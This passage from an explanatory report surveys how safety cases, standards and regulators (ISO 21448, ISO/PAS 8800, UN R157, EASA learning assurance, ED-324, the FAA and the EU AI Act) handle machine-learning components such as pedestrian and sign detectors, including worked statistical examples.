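The two branches don't explain how a particular improvement, such as adding images of construction workers, lowers the failure rate. Burton supplies this connection with a causal model. A limitation in the training data or the design leaves the model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs trigger it, and the model makes an error. If nothing later in the system compensates for the error, it becomes a safety-related failure. Evidence can address any point in this chain, and Burton divides it into four categories:

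1. Direct measurement of the failure rate.
2. Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, such as how its errors are distributed and how it responds to small changes in the input.
3. Measures during operation that catch or compensate for errors.
4. Measures during design, such as criteria for training data and the choice of network.

The first category of evidence is the most direct but can't cover every situation on the road. The second shows where the model is weak but doesn't give the failure rate of the whole system. Operational measures catch only some kinds of error, and tests from the first two categories must confirm the benefit of design measures. Burton therefore sets a target for each relevant property of the model and, where needed, a minimum share of the corresponding errors that operational measures must catch. Even when the evidence meets these targets, engineers still have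 to infer that the real failure rate is acceptable. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith", which the evidence should make as small as possible.

Part of Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector shows how the categories work together:

| Error | Insufficiency | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Small changes to the image alter the answer | Train on deliberately disturbed images | Calculate how large a change the answer can withstand |
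| Missed pedestrian | The model doesn't generalise to new cases | Balance the training set | Compare with data from other sensors |
| False detection | The model doesn't generalise to new cases | None listed | Detect out-of-distribution inputs |

In SMIRK, the last of these measures reduced false detections but also caused the system to miss people. It missed the construction worker because the filter rejected the detection. His clothes triggered the rejection, probably because the development data included only three people. Adding more varied clothing to that data might therefore help, whereas the average miss rate of 3.2% does not point to any particular remedy. Burton acknowledges that engineers must identify such causes partly by judgement and partly by looking for correlations. Burton also criticises safety engineers for describing processes and arguments without setting detailed criteria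 for the evidence, and machine-learning researchers for improving individual measures without showing that these together achieve acceptable safety.

UL 4600 does not prescribe the techniques behind the safety case, so a manufacturer could use AMLAS, the two branches, Burton's categories or a combination. This flexibility suits a technology whose methods change every few years. It also makes assessment harder, because the assessor has to judge whether the argument is sound without a table of recommended methods to compare the work with, as ISO 26262 provides.

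### Looking for what would defeat the argument

A long argument is difficult to judge because confidence in the whole depends on how the doubts about its parts are related. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It could be as high as 95% if the same circumstance would make all of them false, or as low as 50% if no two could be false together. When several pieces of evidence support one claim, a shared source of doubt lowers confidence instead of raising it. Two test campaigns that each leave a doubt of 5% would together leave 0.25% if their doubts were unrelated. But if both relied on the same faulty labels, the second campaign might hardly reduce the doubt.

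Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to make such weaknesses visible. One of its rules is that the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one wherever possible, not just suggest it. SMIRK's hazard workshop identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and needless braking. Controlling both makes the braking system safe only if there are no others, so the argument needs a claim that the list is complete, with its own evidence. If a team can't support that claim, it has to acknowledge the gap.

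Another rule concerns the weight of evidence. Evidence is strong if we would expect to see it when the claim is true and would not expect it when the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to express this, including the measure

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)]

where *P*(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Take the claim that a detector recognises people whatever they wear, and the evidence that it passed a test with three simulated people. With invented numbers, a detector that deserves the claim might pass with a probability of 90%, and one that doesn't might still pass with a probability of 60%. The weight is then 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. If the test used 300 people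 in varied clothes and a poor detector had only a 10% chance of passing, the weight would be 0.8. Adding more images of the same three people would hardly change it.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, but think that judgements such as "low" or "high" already help. The main benefit is that the team must consider what it would expect to see if it were wrong. In their example, engineers used an earlier version of a system to validate a method for judging test results. If the requirements have changed since, that validation may at first look like strong support, but it provides no evidence about the changed parts. The same caution applies to a retrained detector.

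The third remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for its claim, such as when evidence from three simulated people is used to support a claim about everyone. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the construction worker's miss rate. The team records each defeater and either shows that it is mistaken or changes the system or the argument. It may also write a countercase, a complete argument that the system is unsafe. The work is finished when the team has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but the team should know what they are and have consciously accepted them.

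These rules address confirmation bias more directly than a late outside review does, but they can't remove it, because a team may search half-heartedly for reasons to reject its own product. The rules are also largely untested. Bloomfield and Rushby support them with experience of existing methods, ideas from the philosophy of knowledge and small worked examples, none of which shows how many more faults a team would find by following them. AMLAS has had wider use, in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but Paterson and colleagues claim only that the published studies show some evidence of its applicability. They are still evaluating how well it works and list basic open questions, such as how to define precise measures for safety requirements.

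### Beyond supervised learning

AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a component learns which actions bring the most reward, often by trial and error in a simulator, so there may be no fixed, labelled dataset to check at stage 3. An early attempt to apply AMLAS to reinforcement learning used the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment involve so much uncertainty. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work together to define an unsafe treatment. AMLAS-RL, published in 2025, adapts the method to reinforcement learning.

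Stage 1, which requires a description of the component's task and surroundings, is difficult for general-purpose AI. A braking system has one task, but people use large language models for purposes their developers never considered. Templates published in 2026 extend safety cases to such systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

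## How standards and regulators are changing their demands

Standards and regulators determine what evidence manufacturers must show an assessor. In 2024, Ullrich and colleagues counted more than a hundred new standards in preparation. The documents that matter most for learned components differ in the activities they prescribe, the data or measured results they require, and whether they specify how good a result must be.

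### Targets that the manufacturer sets

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers performance insufficiencies. It requires the development team to list conditions that could trigger a hazard, test the function in the known ones, search for others through driving and simulation, and monitor the function after release. Unlike ISO 26262, it also requires the team to state how much risk may remain and to collect evidence that the target has been met.

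An annex shows how to turn a tolerable rate of harm into something a team can test. If *A* is the tolerable rate, the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour is

*R* = *A* / (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃)

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the behaviour happens in a situation where it could cause harm, *P*₂ is the probability that nobody then prevents the accident, and *P*₃ is the probability that the accident is severe enough to count.

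In an example with invented numbers, a team tolerates one serious injury from needless emergency braking in 100 million hours of driving. Another car is following closely 5% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 2% of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury. Each needless braking therefore has a 0.0001 chance of causing a serious injury, so the team can allow one in 10,000 hours. To show at 95% confidence that the car meets this limit, the team needs about 30,000 hours of driving without any needless braking. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours.

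The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities, and the standard leaves the team to set these and the tolerable rate. If the team assumed that 1% of following drivers fail to stop, it would need only 3,000 hours.

### The AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 for road vehicles that use AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262. Teams still follow ISO 26262 for hardware failures and conventional software faults, and they still derive test cases with its methods, such as testing at boundary values.

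Hawkins shows how the lifecycle works in the stop-sign example that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in January 2025. The example quotes 29 requirements from ISO/PAS 8800, spread over four phases:

| Phase | Requirements quoted | One of them | What the team does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | 6 | Trace each refined requirement to its source | Derives limits for missed, false and misplaced signs from an analysis of the whole car |
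| Design | 8 | Justify the choice of AI technology | Adapts a network from a self-driving truck and records why |
| Data | 7 | Trace dataset requirements to safety requirements | Writes five data requirements from two requirements on performance and robustness |
| Verification and validation | 8 | Give every test case pass and fail criteria | Tests the detector against a mean average precision of 0.90 |

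None of the 29 requirements contains a numerical threshold, so the team has to set its own and justify them. It also has to tell the engineers responsible for the whole car about the conditions in which the detector does not meet the requirements. Those engineers might then prevent the car from driving in fog above a certain density.

The example shows how hard the justification can be. The stated aim is for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The reported evidence is that the detector keeps its precision of 0.90 up to a certain setting of artificial haze. Nobody measured how well people recognise the same signs in the same haze, so the result doesn't show whether the detector meets the aim. An assessor who checked only that a threshold existed and that the detector passed it could miss this.

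### UN tests of the whole car

UN Regulation No. 157 does contain pass marks. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that take over driving on motorways and similar roads, within one lane in its original version. Among other things, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. The formula follows from the physics of braking. A car that slows at 6 m/s² needs a distance of *v*²/(2 × 6) to lose the difference in speed, and dividing this by *v* gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the brakes to build up force. If the car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 m. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

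Such a test works equally well for a learned component and for hand-written code, because the testers look only at what the car does. However, a small number of tests puts only a loose limit on the failure rate. If a car avoids a collision in all 20 cut-ins on a test track, its failure rate in similar cut-ins could still be up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The regulation therefore combines the tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and requires the manufacturer to report safety-relevant events after approval.

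In January 2026, the responsible UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving that relies less on fixed test manoeuvres. Manufacturers would submit a safety case, undergo an audit of their safety management and report on their cars in service. The draft describes the overall level of safety in words, by comparison with a competent and careful human driver. Such a rule can cover city streets, where nobody could list all the necessary tests, but it leaves much more to the approval authority's judgement.

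### From a general report to requirements

Outside the car industry, the starting point is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for manufacturers.

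Its most useful idea is a classification. Engineers first ask what the AI is for, since a network that triggers the brakes needs more scrutiny than one that has no effect on a safety function. They then ask how well existing methods can deal with the technology:

- In class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards. The four-neuron braking network from earlier would probably belong here, because a verifier can check it completely.
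- In class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that together reduce the risk sufficiently. A pedestrian detector with well-chosen data, tests and monitors might qualify.
- In class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

For most learned components, the distinction between classes II and III matters most, but the report can't provide a general rule for separating them. The whole safety case for a pedestrian detector has to establish whether data checks and statistical tests are "enough".

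The successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report into a technical specification. The first part is titled "Requirements", and the scope BSI describes for it is the same as the report's. The third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can change considerably, so manufacturers of industrial equipment do not yet have a stable text to work to.

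### Integrity levels for AI

A safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the harm a function could do, not on how the function works, so two learned components can have the same SIL even though one is far harder to assure. To address this, Simon Diemert and colleagues proposed a separate grade in 2023, the AI-SIL, which combines the SIL with the complexity of the task. The AI-SIL determines which development and verification methods the team should use.

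Diemert and colleagues judge complexity by two properties. Input entropy measures how varied and unpredictable the inputs are, and output non-determinism is the extent to which the input leaves the correct output undetermined. A switch with two equally likely positions provides one bit of entropy, while a greyscale image of only 52 × 52 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can provide up to 21,632 bits. Unlike a pedestrian detector, Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude function has a handful of numerical inputs and a conventional algorithm that supplies the right answers. If a failure of either could do the same harm, the two systems would have the same SIL but different AI-SILs.

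This would give teams a reason to choose simpler tasks, such as detecting any obstacle instead of recognising pedestrians. They would also not have to apply methods meant for camera images to a network with five inputs.

The grade is hard to measure in a way that reflects how difficult the task is. Fog lowers an image's entropy by making its pixels more alike, even though it makes pedestrians harder to see. Two teams could also describe the same task differently and arrive at different grades, much as engineers already disagree about the ASIL of a braking function.

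A more serious objection is that a grade is only as good as the methods attached to it, and engineers have even less experience with methods for machine learning than with those for conventional software. The name could also mislead buyers. Because a SIL comes with a numerical target for random hardware failures, they might assume that a detector with "AI-SIL 3" misses people as rarely as a SIL 3 relay fails. The AI-SIL determines how much work the team does but does not specify a miss rate.

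Aviation has kept its existing assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither the European nor the US regulator lets a learned component use a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. The regulators handle the added difficulty by requiring different evidence and, for now, keeping learned components out of the most critical functions.

### Learning assurance in aviation

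According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, wanted assurance to shift its focus to whether the data are correct and representative, and to how the learning works. EASA thought the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs well enough on new data.

The result is a method called learning assurance. EASA sets it out in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, as a W-shaped process. The W keeps the conventional V-model for the system as a whole and inserts the work on data and training into the middle. For a network that recognises airport signs, the work would go roughly like this:

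1. The team writes the network's requirements and describes its operational design domain. The description includes properties of the camera, such as blur from vibration.
2. It writes data quality requirements, which cover the origin of the images, the labelling, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the datasets.
3. It collects and labels the images, checks them against those requirements and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
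4. Before training, it chooses the type of model and the performance measures, and decides which values are acceptable.
5. It trains the network and evaluates it on the test set. It also tries noisy images, unfamiliar ones and images designed to mislead the network.
6. It converts the network for the aircraft's computer and checks that the converted version still behaves like the original.

If a test at step 5 fails and the team goes back to improve the data or the training, it may have to collect a new test set.

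EASA requires measured results at several of these steps, a change from DO-178C, but the applicant sets and documents the acceptable values. To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and counting the images in each, but it accepts that most cases still need extensive expert judgement.

#### The required generalisation bound

One of EASA's objectives asks for more than a test result. The applicant should provide a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error rate during development and its error rate in use. EASA gives this formula from statistical learning theory:

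gap < √{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N*}

*N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is the probability that the bound fails. *d* is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that models of this type can fit however the examples are labelled. Flexible models have a large *d*, so they can fit their training data without learning anything that carries over to new data.

If *d* is one million, which is modest for a neural network, and the team has ten million images, the bound is about 0.55 at *δ* = 5%. Under this formula, a network with a 1% error rate on its training images could have an error rate of up to 56% in use. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would require about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the team has an unreasonable amount of training data.

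EASA therefore allows bounds from a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. About 15,000 independent test images are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Applicants will probably meet the objective this way, which in practice makes it a requirement for statistical testing. Both bounds assume a representative sample.

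#### The status of EASA's rules

The concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can already use it as a basis for approving individual projects. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present.

Regulators are developing binding rules separately. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to reply to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

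### The joint standard and the FAA's objection

Airlines fly the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, so manufacturers want one method that U.S. and European regulators both accept, as they have with DO-178C for conventional software. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing such a standard since 2019, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard uses the same W-shaped process and idea of learning assurance as EASA.

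The standard is late. In mid-2025, EUROCAE gave a target date of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's current *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A document with supporting information and another on use cases are due in June 2027, so early users may be without them for six months.

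The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning with a model that stays fixed in operation. It will apply only to functions up to level C, so developers won't be able to use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. It will also leave out human factors and information security.

The US regulator, the FAA, has a more basic objection. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for several properties of the model and to show that the deployed system meets them. For the sign recogniser, these might look like this:

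| Property | A possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | The output agrees with the correct label on the data used for development |
| Behaviour | The network reports signs inside its operational design domain, and its output outside it is harmless |
| Expected error | It misses no more than one image in ten in use |
| Level of confidence | The team can support that figure at 95% confidence |
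| Sensitivity | A slight change in brightness does not change the answer |
| Data completeness | The data cover all permitted kinds of weather and light |

This is the closest any of the regulators has come to data-driven assurance. The objection has merit, because a well-documented training process can still put a poor network on the aircraft. But the FAA's own list shows that evaluating the finished model isn't enough, because an assessor can't judge whether the data are complete by running the network.

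In its first agreed machine-learning case, the FAA looked at the development process as well as test results, even though the network was simple and only advised the pilot. Collins Aerospace chose its cruising-altitude function as a trial because this advisory role puts it at level D, one above the lowest. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, details of the datasets and training procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions in individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, see the case as proof that existing procedures can handle machine learning. It is weaker evidence for perception, where the right answers come from human labels.

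EASA already requires most of the evidence on the FAA's list, including test performance, robustness to small changes and complete data, so the two regulators disagree more about emphasis than about kinds of evidence. The disagreement could still be expensive, because a manufacturer that can't use one set of documents for both regulators has to do part of the certification work twice.

### Approval problems in rail and machinery

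Suppose a railway wants to run driverless trains on an ordinary line and needs a camera system that detects people on the track. Under EU rules, the railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

No established code of practice covers learned obstacle detection. A human driver is a poor basis for comparison, because railways have little data on how often drivers overlook people, and a driver is not a technical system with a known failure rate. The risk therefore has to be estimated explicitly. For a technical function whose failure could directly kill a small number of people, the rules require no further risk reduction if the failure rate is no more than one in ten million operating hours. Showing this by testing would take about 30 million hours without a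 failure, or 34 years with 100 trains running day and night.

It is also unclear whether the target fits, because it was written for failures of technical functions, and a missed person may instead be the result of a performance insufficiency. The target may also be too strict, since a fast train often can't stop in time even when its driver sees someone. A detector that falls far short of the target might save as many lives as a driver does, but the railway would need data on drivers to show this.

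The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For many other components, a manufacturer can avoid independent assessment by following recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Whether a factory robot's learned camera system, which stops the arm when someone reaches into its workspace, needs independent assessment may therefore depend on how "self-evolving behaviour" is defined.

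The robot's network evolved during training, but its weights have been fixed since. If "self-evolving" includes training, the network always needs an outside assessment, but if the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, it may not. The narrow reading would be odd for safety, because a detector with fixed weights can also miss a hand. Under either reading, the assessor needs criteria, and the established machinery standards judge software mainly by how it was developed. An assessor who follows them could examine the code around the network closely and still have little to say about how often the network misses a hand.

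### The EU AI Act's duties on data, risk and monitoring

The AI Act covers AI across all industries and places its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. Three of those duties overlap with safety assurance.

Under the duty on data, training, validation and test datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health and safety. The duty on risk management requires them to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. After sale, they must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance. They must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, and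 sooner if someone has died.

Setting thresholds before the test has the same advantage here as in the FDA's change control plans, but the Act does not specify the thresholds or define "sufficiently representative". Technical standards are supposed to do both.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it applies in stages. The duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU safety laws. An amendment proposed in November 2025 postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval of the amended rules in June.

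These duties do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains. Lawmakers must take them into account when writing rules for each sector, which is why EASA's proposed specifications refer to the Act. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that the Act and the aviation rules must fit together. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore encounter the Act's ideas on data and monitoring mainly through EASA's requirements.

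### A process for handling data

This is how the documents compare in December 2026:

| Document | Status | Activities it prescribes | Data or results it requires | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Find and test conditions that trigger hazards; monitor after release | Evidence that the remaining risk meets a target | The manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Derive requirements, analyse and manage datasets, verify | Checked datasets and test results | The manufacturer |
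| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Manage safety under audit; report events | Tests of the whole car | The regulation, for certain manoeuvres |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024; successor in draft | None; describes methods | None | Nobody |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 published; issue 03 proposed | W-shaped learning assurance | Checked datasets, test results and a generalisation bound | The applicant |
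| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | W-shaped learning assurance, up to level C | Checked datasets and test results | The applicant |
| EU rail rules | In force | Assess risk in one of three ways | A failure rate, if the railway estimates risk explicitly | The rules, for technical failures |
| AI Act | In force; high-risk duties postponed | Manage risk, govern data, monitor after sale | Suitable datasets, test results, data from use | The provider |

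ISO/PAS 8800, EASA's guidance and the joint aviation standard (ED-324) mostly prescribe a process for handling data, in which a team writes requirements for its datasets, traces and checks them, and records its decisions. None of these documents replaces process with data. In 2025, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 under a title that began with "Process Standard".

Even so, the newer documents make a substantial change by requiring teams to measure performance, however good their records are. Under ISO 26262 or DO-178C, a team could complete every required step without measuring how often its software fails. Assessors now also have to examine datasets, which conventional software standards hardly mention.

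Only the UN regulation and the rail rules contain numerical pass marks for safety performance, and neither sets one for a learned component by itself. The UN regulation applies its limits to the car's behaviour, and the rail target concerns the failure of a complete function. Leaving out a mark for the component is reasonable because a detector's acceptable miss rate depends on the rest of the system, as in Pai's airport example. A single figure for all detectors would be too strict for some systems and dangerous for others.

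Letting manufacturers set their own thresholds has drawbacks. Two companies can set different thresholds for the same function and both comply. An assessor has to judge whether a threshold is strict enough, which takes more expertise than checking that a detector passed it. Teams without a better source may also copy numbers from worked examples, as the SMIRK team did, and they could do the same with the precision of 0.90 in BSI's stop-sign example.

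Standards could reduce these drawbacks without setting a miss rate. They could require teams to derive each threshold from a tolerable rate of harm, as ISO 21448's annex does, and they could set the confidence level. Neither EASA's objectives nor the requirements that Hawkins quotes from ISO/PAS 8800 set a confidence level, although it greatly affects how much testing is needed. A claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 needs about 2,300 tests without a failure at 90% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%. Regulators could also approve the thresholds before testing begins, as the FDA does for planned changes to medical devices. The manufacturer would still propose each threshold, but the regulator, which has less interest in a low one, would have to accept it.
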